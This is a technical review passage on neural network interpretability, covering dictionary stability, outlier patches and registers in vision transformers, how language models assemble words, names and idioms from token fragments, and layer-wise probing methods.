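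An auditor could reasonably choose to use only the entries that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several runs, kept the most stable ones, and trained them briefly again. The resulting dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's states nearly as well as an ordinary one. For entries that don't recur, an auditor who knew the region could notice that something in it had changed, but couldn't tell which concept.

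These figures are all for token vectors. A dictionary for sentence vectors may be harder to reproduce if a sentence needs more active entries than a token does. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active entries from 32 to 80, the unstable share rose from 5% to 12% and the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. Repeating the experiment on SONAR vectors would show whether sentence dictionaries are harder to reproduce, and would take fairly little work.

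### Reading a direction and moving along it

Even a perfect probe for a real concept doesn't provide a way to change that concept. Suppose a two-dimensional vector stores niceness along $(1, 0)$ and kindness along $(0.6, 0.8)$, two directions that overlap. To read niceness without interference from kindness, a probe needs the weights $(1, -0.75)$, since

$$(1, -0.75)\cdot(1, 0) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (1, -0.75)\cdot(0.6, 0.8) = 0.$$

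An auditor who then adds $(1, -0.75)$ to the vector to make Dave nicer raises niceness by 1.56 but also lowers kindness by 0.94. The right direction is $(1, 0)$, which the network uses to represent niceness. The probe's direction matches it only if the features don't overlap, and under superposition they usually overlap.

A probe may also find information that the network doesn't use, as happens with some readable directions in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Coordinate 654 in SONAR would be a good first test because its content is clear. One could encode "Dave is nice.", move this coordinate towards the values typical of longer texts, and decode the result. If the decoder uses the coordinate as a token count, it should produce a longer sentence that still calls Dave nice. If the sentence is unchanged, the decoder probably gets the length from somewhere else.

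## Tests of whether image-patch vectors describe their patch

Image-patch vectors are easier to check than sentence vectors. Researchers know each patch's position and pixels exactly, while nobody has a complete list of what a sentence vector should hold.

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of equal squares, called patches. In the base-size version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels. The network maps the patch's 588 colour values linearly to a vector with 768 entries and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. At this point the vector describes its patch by construction, and it has enough entries to hold all the colour values. Ordinary transformer layers then use attention to let each patch vector take in information from all the others. Most models also have a *class token*, an extra vector that has no patch of its own and serves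 as a summary of the image.

The last layer still produces one vector per patch, so researchers can lay the results over the picture as a heat map. Some heat maps show how much attention each patch receives from the class token. Others show where a feature is active. For example, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) displays feature activity by patch as a segmentation mask, which marks the part of the image that belongs to a concept. When the patches over a rabbit are active, people may infer that the network represents the rabbit there, which is the same inference from unit to content that they make with sentences. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out the unstated assumption that a feature concerns only the patch where it is active.

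### Oversized vectors in plain background

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why a method for locating objects worked well with the original DINO but poorly with DINOv2. In the largest DINOv2, most patch vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as the others and came mostly from plain background patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

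Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to recover each patch's position and pixels. They also trained classifiers to identify the subject of the whole image from a single vector:

| Test | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Average position error | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixel error | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
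| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

An outlier vector from a patch of empty road could thus be used to identify the car elsewhere in the picture far more accurately than a typical patch vector could. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses the vectors of redundant patches to store information about the whole image. The advantage on ImageNet is small, but the results for aircraft and cars are hard to explain otherwise. The outliers still kept some local information, since a patch's exact position could be predicted from them 22.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% by guessing.

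*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on more models. It confirmed the loss of position in the largest DINOv2, where the exact position could be recovered for 45.5% of ordinary patches but only 7.6% of outliers, and it also found outliers in some small models. But in the base-size OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, the exact position could be recovered for only 6.8% of even the ordinary patches. The average error for these patches was 3.9 squares, against 5.35 for always guessing the centre. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's better results to its being trained partly to predict the content of hidden patches, so the training target matters as much as the unit, as it did with SONAR.

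A vector with a large norm can still hold local content. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid in stages, the vectors with the largest norms could be used to identify their position with perfect accuracy, compared with 37.8% for ordinary ones. In Swin, which limits attention to windows, the vectors with the largest norms were slightly better than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels.

### What a locality probe can establish

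A good score shows that a linear readout can recover a patch's position or pixels from its vector. For position, the test partly measures whether the vector keeps information it was given, because the network adds position to every vector before the first layer and the residual stream can carry it forward. Even with a good score, the vector may be mainly about something other than its patch. Fel and colleagues found that late in the base-size DINOv2, position takes up only about two of the 768 dimensions, which leaves many dimensions for information from elsewhere in the image.

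A poor score is also ambiguous, partly because linear probes can miss information. In addition, Baxevanakis and colleagues seem to have trained one probe on all patches before scoring the two groups separately. About 98% of those patches were ordinary, so the probe may be badly suited to the other patches' much longer vectors.

Neither position nor pixel colour is much of a human concept, either, so a patch vector could pass both tests and contain nothing that corresponds to "ear" or "rabbit". As with any probe, success is not evidence that the network uses the information the probe recovers.

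### Registers and the neurons behind the outliers

Darcet and colleagues added a few vectors called *registers* to the input to give the network somewhere else to put global information. The registers had learned starting values, did not correspond to any patch, and were discarded after the last layer. The outliers disappeared when they trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III (a model trained on image labels) this way. One register was enough, though they generally used four.

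With registers, DINOv2's score for locating objects in one photo collection rose from 35.3 to 55.4, and its score for labelling every pixel rose from 46.6 to 47.9. OpenCLIP's object score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, although registers had also removed its outliers. In DINOv2 at least, adding registers made the patch grid match the picture more closely, much as extra constraints had made neural module networks more faithful to their labels.

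Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward network of layer 6. They could move the outliers, even into the shape of a heart, by copying these neurons' highest activity to other squares and setting their activity to zero everywhere else. Switching the neurons off reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the network needs the outliers somewhere.

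This led Jiang and colleagues to a fix that requires no retraining. They added one blank vector to the input and moved the outliers there. In the large DINOv2 model, this raised the object-location score from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers.

Jiang and colleagues' best evidence about patch content comes from pictures with a misleading word written over an object. The original CLIP, an image-and-caption model from OpenAI, chose the label matching the word 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches that contained the word, the rate fell to 7.5%. Covering the word with a plain colour had almost the same effect (7.6%). This suggests that the model largely loses the content of an outlier patch instead of moving it to another patch. The conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of probe, so it avoids the ambiguity of a poor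 probe score.

### Causes and effects in newer models

Jiang and colleagues explain how the outliers form but not why training produces them. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute them to "lazy aggregation", in which the network uses background patches as a shortcut for the meaning of the image. They argue that attention across the whole image and training on coarse labels encourage this. Reducing the background's influence on the class token improved results on 12 benchmarks, which supports their explanation, although the change could have helped for other reasons. Baxevanakis and colleagues still regard the cause as an open question.

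Oversized vectors may also have different causes in different models. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose attention maps were unreadable. The researchers traced the problem to the position vectors of SigLIP, its image encoder. One had a norm of 313, while the average was 22. In this model, the oversized vectors came from the same squares of the grid whatever the image showed. After the team added registers and other places for unused attention to go, the maps followed the bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for.

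Many vision-language models pass patch vectors from an image encoder to a language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that three to five patches per image typically had very large norms, and that the language model gave them about seven times as much attention as the others. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports instead that the language model largely ignores the encoder's high-norm patches and concentrates attention on other image tokens. *Mind the Spike* (2026) treats these as separate phenomena, one starting in the encoder and the other in the language model. How much each matters may vary between models.

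In LLaVA, one such model, Jiang and colleagues found that the encoder's outliers distorted the language model's attention maps. Adding a blank register made the maps clearer but left the average score on eight benchmarks at 46.2, so a model can answer just as well when its attention maps are misleading.

### Counting local and image-wide features

Outliers are a small minority, so the other patch vectors need testing too. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on patch vectors from the last layer of three CLIP encoders. They took two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch, so that most patches appeared in both. A feature that responds to local content should stay active on that content in both crops, while one that depends on the wider image may become active on a different patch.

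For each feature $j$, they compared the activity maps $M_{j,1}$ and $M_{j,2}$ over the shared area, each rescaled to sum to 1:

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)}, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big).$$

EMD is the average distance that activity has to move to turn one map into the other, $D$ is the diagonal of the grid, and $m$ runs over the five images that activate the feature most strongly. Ro and colleagues classed features with a low score as local and the rest as global:

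| Encoder | Local features | Global features | Global share of activity, ordinary patches | Global share of activity, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 17,329 (71%) | 7,247 (29%) | 5% | 89% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 27,887 (85%) | 4,881 (15%) | 5% | 87% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 22,323 (68%) | 10,445 (32%) | 15% | 66% |

Most features are local by this measure, and they account for nearly all the activity on ordinary patches. The exact counts depend on cutoffs that Ro and colleagues chose by eye from gaps in the distribution of scores. There is no separate class for objects. A feature for a whole dog and one for fur would probably both stay in place when the crop shifts, so both would count as local.

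The score may also miss some image-wide features. A feature for outdoor scenes, for example, might be equally active on every patch, so its maps for the two crops would be identical and it would count as local. The score could miss another kind of feature, which Fel and colleagues found when they trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2 with registers. Some of the most important features for recognising rabbits, foxes and cats were active everywhere *except* on the animal. These "Elsewhere" features disappeared when the researchers masked the animal. Someone looking at a heat map could conclude that the network recognises a rabbit by the grass around it, when the feature depends on the rabbit.

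Hundreds of other features in this dictionary were active only on registers and seemed to track properties of the whole picture, such as lighting and motion blur. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) similarly concludes that registers emphasise smooth properties of the scene, such as colour tone.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, challenge the idea that outliers store global information. Using sparse autoencoders, they linked outliers mainly to background and texture. But they labelled each feature by captioning the image patches where it was most active, which assumes that a vector describes its patch. If an outlier in a patch of sky stored the type of an aircraft, the feature could easily be labelled "sky". They also used the small DINOv2, in which neither Darcet and colleagues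 nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found real outliers. Varma, Rufail and colleagues instead counted the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms as outliers, and these may have been fairly ordinary in this model.

### What dense prediction relies on

The best evidence for the usual view that a patch vector describes its patch comes from *dense prediction*, in which a model labels every pixel or estimates its depth. Researchers often do this with a linear readout from frozen patch vectors, which can work well only if most of the vectors contain information about what is at their location.

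Ro and colleagues tested how much this depends on local features. On ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people have labelled every region, they measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the local features from CLIP-B/16 reduced the score from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global features left it at 26.0. The pattern was similar in DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2. But local features make up about 95% of the activity on ordinary patches in CLIP-B/16, and removing that much of any activity would probably lower the score. The result for global features is more informative, because it shows that a linear readout can label regions about as well without them.

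The local content that dense prediction needs can also fade without any outliers. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes DINOv2's successor, reports that during long training the patch vectors gradually became more similar to the class token. Scores for the image as a whole kept improving while dense prediction got worse. The team countered this with *Gram anchoring*, which penalises changes in how similar the patches of an image are to one another. If the rows of $X$ are the current patch vectors and those of $X_0$ come from an earlier version of the model, the penalty is

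$$\|XX^\top - X_0X_0^\top\|^2.$$

Rotating the current vectors doesn't change this penalty, so the penalty doesn't determine what any direction means. It also doesn't guarantee that the vectors keep information about how their patches look. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant that used the original DINO as the reference. In a base-size model, the variant made it much easier to match the same spot across two views of a scene, but had only small and mixed effects on how well probes could recover a patch's appearance.

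## Tracing how transformers assemble words and phrases from fragments

Vision transformers divide every picture along the same grid, regardless of content. Tokenizers adapt to the text, but they also split it without regard to meaning, and ordinary language models have no later stage built to process whole words. These models still form vectors for whole words, and researchers have found fairly precisely where this happens.

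### Why words arrive in pieces

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000. The method ignores meaning, so it can split rarer words into odd pieces. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

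To use a word split into unrelated fragments, such as "patrolling" split into "pat" and "rolling", a model has to build a meaning that the fragments don't provide. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so in "northeastern" the vector at "n" can't include information from "astern". The whole word is first available at its last token, where the vector must come to differ between words with the same ending, such as "poor" and "error" if both end in the token "or".

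Researchers call this process *detokenization*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022 work in which Elhage and others found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" when the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

### The inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (*From Tokens to Words*, 2024) tested whether Llama 2-7B distinguishes real words from nonsense. They made the nonsense by shuffling fragments between real words while keeping each fragment in its usual position, so that "ing" still came at the end. A simple classifier told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy using the vector at the last fragment in layer 13, but with only 61% accuracy using the second-to-last fragment. The model therefore seems to need the complete word to make the distinction, not just a familiar sequence of pieces.

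To recover the words, Kaplan and colleagues then took the vector at a word's last fragment and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of an input token, with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from around layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out every fragment of the original word 64% of the time. They describe the words a model can assemble this way as an *inner lexicon*, which is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. This lexicon is incomplete, since the model did not reproduce about 23% of the multi-token words with vectors from any layer.

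The recovered vectors can also serve as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues added them to Llama 2-7B with a small learned adjustment and left the rest of the model unchanged. On English Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of next tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before the change. When they built the new entries by averaging the fragments' vectors instead, accuracy fell to 47.3%. In Arabic, accuracy was 53.2% with the recovered vectors, 53.5% before the change and 21.1% with the averages. The recovered vectors therefore have a format the model can use, unlike most averages of fragments.

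Feucht and colleagues instead looked for the fragments, training linear probes on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to identify the token at each position and its neighbours. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Other tokens did not show this drop. Feucht and colleagues call the effect *token erasure* and interpret it as a by-product of building a representation of the whole word.

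"Erasure" may be too strong a word. If the model can write out every fragment of a word from its last vector, that vector must still determine the fragments. The vector probably no longer encodes them in the format the probes learned, but identifies a word that the model can spell. The effect also detects individual words poorly. When Feucht and colleagues used it to extract a vocabulary from 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2-7B. Of these, 45% were multi-token words or names, but those words and names covered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, although others were plausible phrases such as "gold medalists".

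Later parts of the network use the assembled words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads that attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole words. Word-by-word translation relies on these heads. Other heads copy one token at a time, which the model needs to repeat nonsense. When the researchers removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

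### Following "po" + "or" through layer 1

These studies show where a word becomes readable but say less about which parts of the network assemble it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, investigated this with words that have a known correct answer. They collected 8,933 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer keeps whole, and forced splits on them. "Table", for example, can enter the model as one token or as "ta" + "ble". If detokenization works, the vector at "ble" should end up like the vector for the intact word. They measure this with a cosine, which they call *canonicity*:

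$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\|h_{\text{split}}\|\,\|h_{\text{whole}}\|},$$

where both vectors come from layer 30 of the model's 32 layers, numbered from zero, and $h_{\text{split}}$ comes from the last fragment. The score tracks behaviour. In the best-scoring fifth of splits, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time. In the worst-scoring fifth, it matched 24% of the time.

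The result can depend heavily on where the split falls, as these examples with unusually large differences show:

| Word | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 |

The split "Show" + "n" is the one that fails, although a person would choose it because it separates the verb from its ending. After this split, the model's most likely continuation is "ights", as though "n" had begun the word "nights". Assembly evidently depends on something other than whether the fragments make sense to people.

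To find out what assembling a word requires, Busigin and Pinter matched successful splits with failed ones that shared a fragment. Some pairs share the last fragment, such as "po" + "or", which scores 0.91 for "poor", and "err" + "or", which scores only 0.48 for "error". The last position starts out the same in both runs, so only attention can bring in the difference between "po" and "err". Other pairs share the first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Here attention should bring in much the same information from "fo", so the outcome must depend on how the network processes "lder" and "od".

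When a model processes "error" as "err" + "or", information from "err" has not yet reached "or" in layer 0. Replacing any component's output at "or" in that layer with its counterpart from a run on "po" + "or" therefore changes nothing. In layer 1, attention adds a vector at "or" that depends on "err". Busigin and Pinter replaced only this vector with its counterpart from the "po" + "or" run and let the rest of the computation continue. The final state at "or" then moved towards the vector for "poor", even though the input was still "error".

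Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits themselves averaged 0.91, so the patch closed about half of the gap:

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} \approx 53\%.$$

No other single component had as large an effect at any layer. With the patch, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact successful word 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. A patch from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9%.

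Layer 1 has a much larger role in joining fragments than in ordinary word sequences. Busigin and Pinter tested whether it simply carries information between any neighbouring tokens by applying the same patch to ordinary word pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, against 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure.

Three attention heads account for most of the effect. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together close 7%. All three together close 39%, more than the sum of their separate effects. The heads deliver information about the first fragment that points slightly towards the finished word but is not yet the vector for "poor". Their output has an average cosine of 0.053 with the intact word's input vector, while random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

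The feed-forward network (or MLP) then receives the vector at the last fragment with this signal added. Its contribution shows up in pairs of words that share a first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". The layer-1 attention outputs in these pairs are nearly identical (an average cosine of 0.95), and swapping them closes only 1% of the gap, while swapping the layer-1 feed-forward outputs closes 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits the first fragment and the feed-forward network combines it with the last.

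The evidence for the second step is weaker than for the first. The feed-forward network receives "lder" as part of its input, so its output would carry information about "lder" even if the network didn't combine the fragments. Swapping this output might transfer only information about the last fragment, not an assembled "folder". In the pairs with the same last fragment, where this can't happen, the most effective feed-forward swap, in layer 2, closed only 28% of the gap. Patching in the output from a different word that ends in "lder" would help separate the two explanations.

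A separate test does show that the network depends on this component. Setting the layer-1 feed-forward output at the last fragment to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Zeroing the layer-0 output lowered it by a similar amount, but zeroing outputs beyond layer 3 had little effect.

### Longer words and other models

When a word has more than two fragments, the middle ones pass information along. "Anticipation" and "participation" can both end in "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", so the model has to carry "ant" or "part" across two positions. Busigin and Pinter disrupted this by replacing the states at the middle fragments with those from the failed run. Canonicity dropped by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. Each position relays information for only two or three layers, and positions later in the word do so in later layers.

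Words with more fragments need only a few more layers. Copying the whole state at the last position closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Most of this increase comes from adding the third fragment. When two three-token words differ only in the middle fragment, layer 3 is enough, compared with layer 5 when they differ in the first. The number of layers needed therefore depends on how far information has to travel as well as on the number of fragments.

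Busigin and Pinter found the same division between attention and feed-forward networks in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The assembly mostly takes place in the first 6–30% of layers, and its depth depends on how the model encodes position:

| Position encoding | Models | Layer for two fragments | Layer for four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, three Pythia models, Llama 2, Gemma 2 | 1–3 | 5–6 |
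| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | two OPT models, GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models | 5–10 | 11–17 |

The layers reported are the first at which copying the last fragment's state closes at least 80% of the gap. Rotary encoding and ALiBi make attention depend on the distance between tokens, so a head can easily pick out the previous token. With learned absolute encoding, each position has its own vector, and the network may need several layers to work out which token comes just before another. Busigin and Pinter offer this explanation as an untested hypothesis.

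Other differences between the models explain the split less well. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same tokenizer and training corpus but fall into different groups. However, they also differ in size, and the natural next experiment would be to train the same model twice with different position encodings, which this comparison did not include.

So a network may contain a unit that people can name even if its designers gave that unit no level. The unit doesn't occupy a whole layer, either. In Llama 2-7B, a split word is largely assembled at its last fragment by layer 2, while neighbouring positions in the same layer may hold unfinished fragments. In OPT-6.7B, this happens by layer 10. An auditor could not tell from an architecture diagram where to look in either model. As with the paragraph gists in Llama 3.2, finding word-like vectors at a designed word level would be only weak evidence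 for the design, because such vectors can form without that level.

An auditor might also want to know when assembly has failed. Busigin and Pinter took the average early-layer vector for successful splits, $\mu_{\text{s}}$, and the average for failed ones, $\mu_{\text{f}}$, and used the direction between them as a probe:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{s}} - \mu_{\text{f}}}{\|\mu_{\text{s}} - \mu_{\text{f}}\|}.$$

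When they applied this probe at layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, a random successful split scored higher than a random failed one with probability 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across the twelve models, this probability ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. A direction learned from isolated words in Llama 2-7B also separated successful from failed splits for other words in sentences (0.91), so it doesn't just encode which words were in the training set.

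Two choices make these scores look better than they should. Busigin and Pinter used only the best and worst fifths of splits, leaving out the middle cases that would be hardest to classify. They also kept the training and test words separate but let the two sets share fragments, so the probe might have partly learned that certain last fragments, such as "n" or "d", tend to fail. Such a probe would still be useful as a warning, but its scores would be weaker evidence of whether the network had assembled the word.

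### Lookup or composition

The researchers disagree about what the feed-forward network does when it produces the word. One view treats the network as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes its output as

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where each key $k_i$ detects a pattern in the input $x$, the function $\phi$ determines how strongly the match counts, and each value $v_i$ is a vector to add. On this view, the combination of "un", "h" and "appiness" matches one or more keys, and their values supply the vector for "unhappiness".

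Kaplan and colleagues favour retrieval of this kind. They found that the feed-forward output often resembled the intact word's vector a few layers before the full state at that position did. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect. The test is somewhat circular, because they used the same method to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the loss.

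A second test avoids that problem. Kaplan and colleagues split country names into fragments and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy was 88% with the model intact, 74% after random removals and 41% after they removed the outputs that matched the country's name. This is good evidence that the model needs those outputs to use the word, but it doesn't show that the model retrieved them as stored entries instead of computing them from the fragments.

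Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer-1 feed-forward output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They argue that the absence of any sudden step rules out discrete lookup.

Scaling the feed-forward output probably doesn't show whether the network retrieves a complete stored vector $v$. Even if it did retrieve one, scaling would change the state from $x + v$ to $x + \alpha v$, and the cosine between that state and the intact word's vector would still vary smoothly with $\alpha$. The experiment changes the strength of the answer after the network has produced it. To test how the network arrives at the answer, one could gradually change the *input*, for example by moving the attention signal from "err" to "po" in small steps. Under strict lookup, the feed-forward output should switch abruptly from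 one word to the other.

The two positions may be more similar than they sound. The memory view's formula is a weighted sum in which many keys can match partially. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft" because it combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer. The two accounts would differ most on words that a model never saw in training. A network that composes words from their parts should often produce a usable vector for such a word, but one that relies on stored entries should not. The 23% of words that were never recovered might lack an entry, though the decoding method could also have missed them.

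### Names

Busigin and Pinter's method requires a single-token version of each word, so it excludes the rare words, technical terms and names that most depend on detokenization. They also tested only English words and models with at most 7.1 billion parameters. Studies of names relax the single-token requirement by testing whether a model can write out the name, as Kaplan and colleagues did with words.

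In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained one vector per layer to prompt an otherwise unchanged model to write out a name from a single internal state. Using only the state at a name's last token, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, even with prompts trained for those sequences. Morand and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models have a special way of representing names.

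Some of the 65% reflects guessing, however. In Phi-2, one of the best models, 33% of names could be recovered from the last token's input vector alone, before any layer had processed it, because some names are only one token long and others are easy to guess from their endings. The layers add roughly another 30 percentage points, which is still substantial. Random sequences are an imperfect control because they are harder to guess than names.

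Researchers often assume that they should look for a model's representation of a name at the name's last token. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), for example, reports results from that position because several earlier studies had found information about the named thing concentrated there. Morand and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that the last token stores the whole name. When they let Phi-2 see the original text as well, its accuracy rose from 64% to 93%. The model can apparently copy less common names from the text without having stored all of each name in one vector. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its length in tokens.

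How well a vector stores a name is also separate from how well it stores facts about the name's bearer. Averaging the vectors of all a name's tokens made the name easier to write out than using the last token's vector, but it worked less well for getting from a landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower, to its country with a linear map. SONAR's training involved a similar trade-off between wording and meaning. In these models, the last token's vector seems better suited to meaning than to spelling, so a failure to recover the spelling from it doesn't show that the model has failed to identify the person or place.

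### Idioms

An idiom such as "kick the bucket" poses the same problem as "patrolling", except that its parts are words with their own meanings. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) compared sentences such as "That was a piece of cake" with altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake". It measured how closely Gemma 2-2B's state at the last token resembled its state for "That was easy". By layer 4, the cosine similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the altered versions.

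Gomes then replaced connections in the network with those from the altered sentences and kept only the ones that the figurative meaning depended on. For eight idioms, attention between the tokens mattered mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this processing happened at the last token. Words are processed in the same order, with attention gathering the pieces before later processing produces the meaning. However, Gomes decided partly by judgement how strong an effect a connection needed to count as important.

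One attention head in layer 2 had a sizeable effect on six of the eight idioms. Gomes found no general direction for "part of an idiom" that this head used. Attention depends on a match score between the current token and each earlier one. For "bucket", the score was 72 with "kicked", but 50, 10 and 22 with "hit", "missed" and "faced", which begin other idioms. The head appears to match the words of particular idioms. So a network can have a component that helps with a category people recognise without having a direction for that category.

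Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, studied 245 idioms in unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A continuation such as "old" suggests that he died, while "angry" suggests that he kicked a container. For each idiom, they chose 20 tokens that favoured each reading and summed the model's probabilities for them. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the layer-1 attention output over the idiom with an average lowered the total for the figurative reading by 0.30 and raised the total for the literal reading by 0.16. After layer 4, the same kind of replacement had little effect.

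Oh and colleagues also tested whether these early components were enough to produce the figurative reading. They copied the activity of the early feed-forward networks and 20 selected heads from the idiom into a literal paraphrase, such as "kick the container". The figurative total rose by 0.17 on average and the literal one fell by 0.29, while copying random components changed almost nothing. They describe the early stage as detokenization that compresses the idiom into one figurative representation. Tests on a larger Llama model and two Qwen models gave similar results.

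But the model also keeps the literal meaning. From the middle layers onwards, the figurative reading passes mainly through the token after the idiom ("because" in this example), while the literal reading passes more directly from the idiom to the point of prediction. Context helps to decide between them. If an earlier sentence says that a vending machine ate his coins, the model still begins to retrieve the figurative meaning, but attention in layers 3 to 7 shifts the balance towards the literal one. Someone who inspected only the vector at "bucket" in an early layer could therefore find the figurative meaning there and wrongly conclude that the model would use it.

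## Observations of abstraction forming across the layers of one module

When "poor" is split into "po" and "or" in Llama 2-7B, the state at "or" starts as the vector for that fragment and comes to resemble the vector for "poor" within a few layers. By the last layer, the model uses the state to predict the next word. All of these states belong to one position in one module. A label such as "word level" fits each of them even though their content changes, because it names only the unit, which stays the same.

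For the label to describe the module's content, that content would also have to stay much the same from the module's first layer to its last. Ordinary transformers are a good test of this because researchers have measured them layer by layer in several ways.

### Following content through the layers

One method is to train a separate probe on each layer and compare the scores. To discount what a probe gains just by recognising words, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced. They give each word a random label, train a second probe on these labels, and subtract its score:

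$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on real labels} - \text{score on random labels}.$$

A probe that only recognises words does about equally well on both tasks, so its selectivity is close to zero.

Another method is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate state $h_\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the final state into a score for every token. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. Early layers often give nonsense, which could mean that they contain nothing a person could name or that they store it in a different format.

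Researchers can also remove a layer by passing its input straight to the next one, or swap two neighbouring layers, and then measure how much the output changes.

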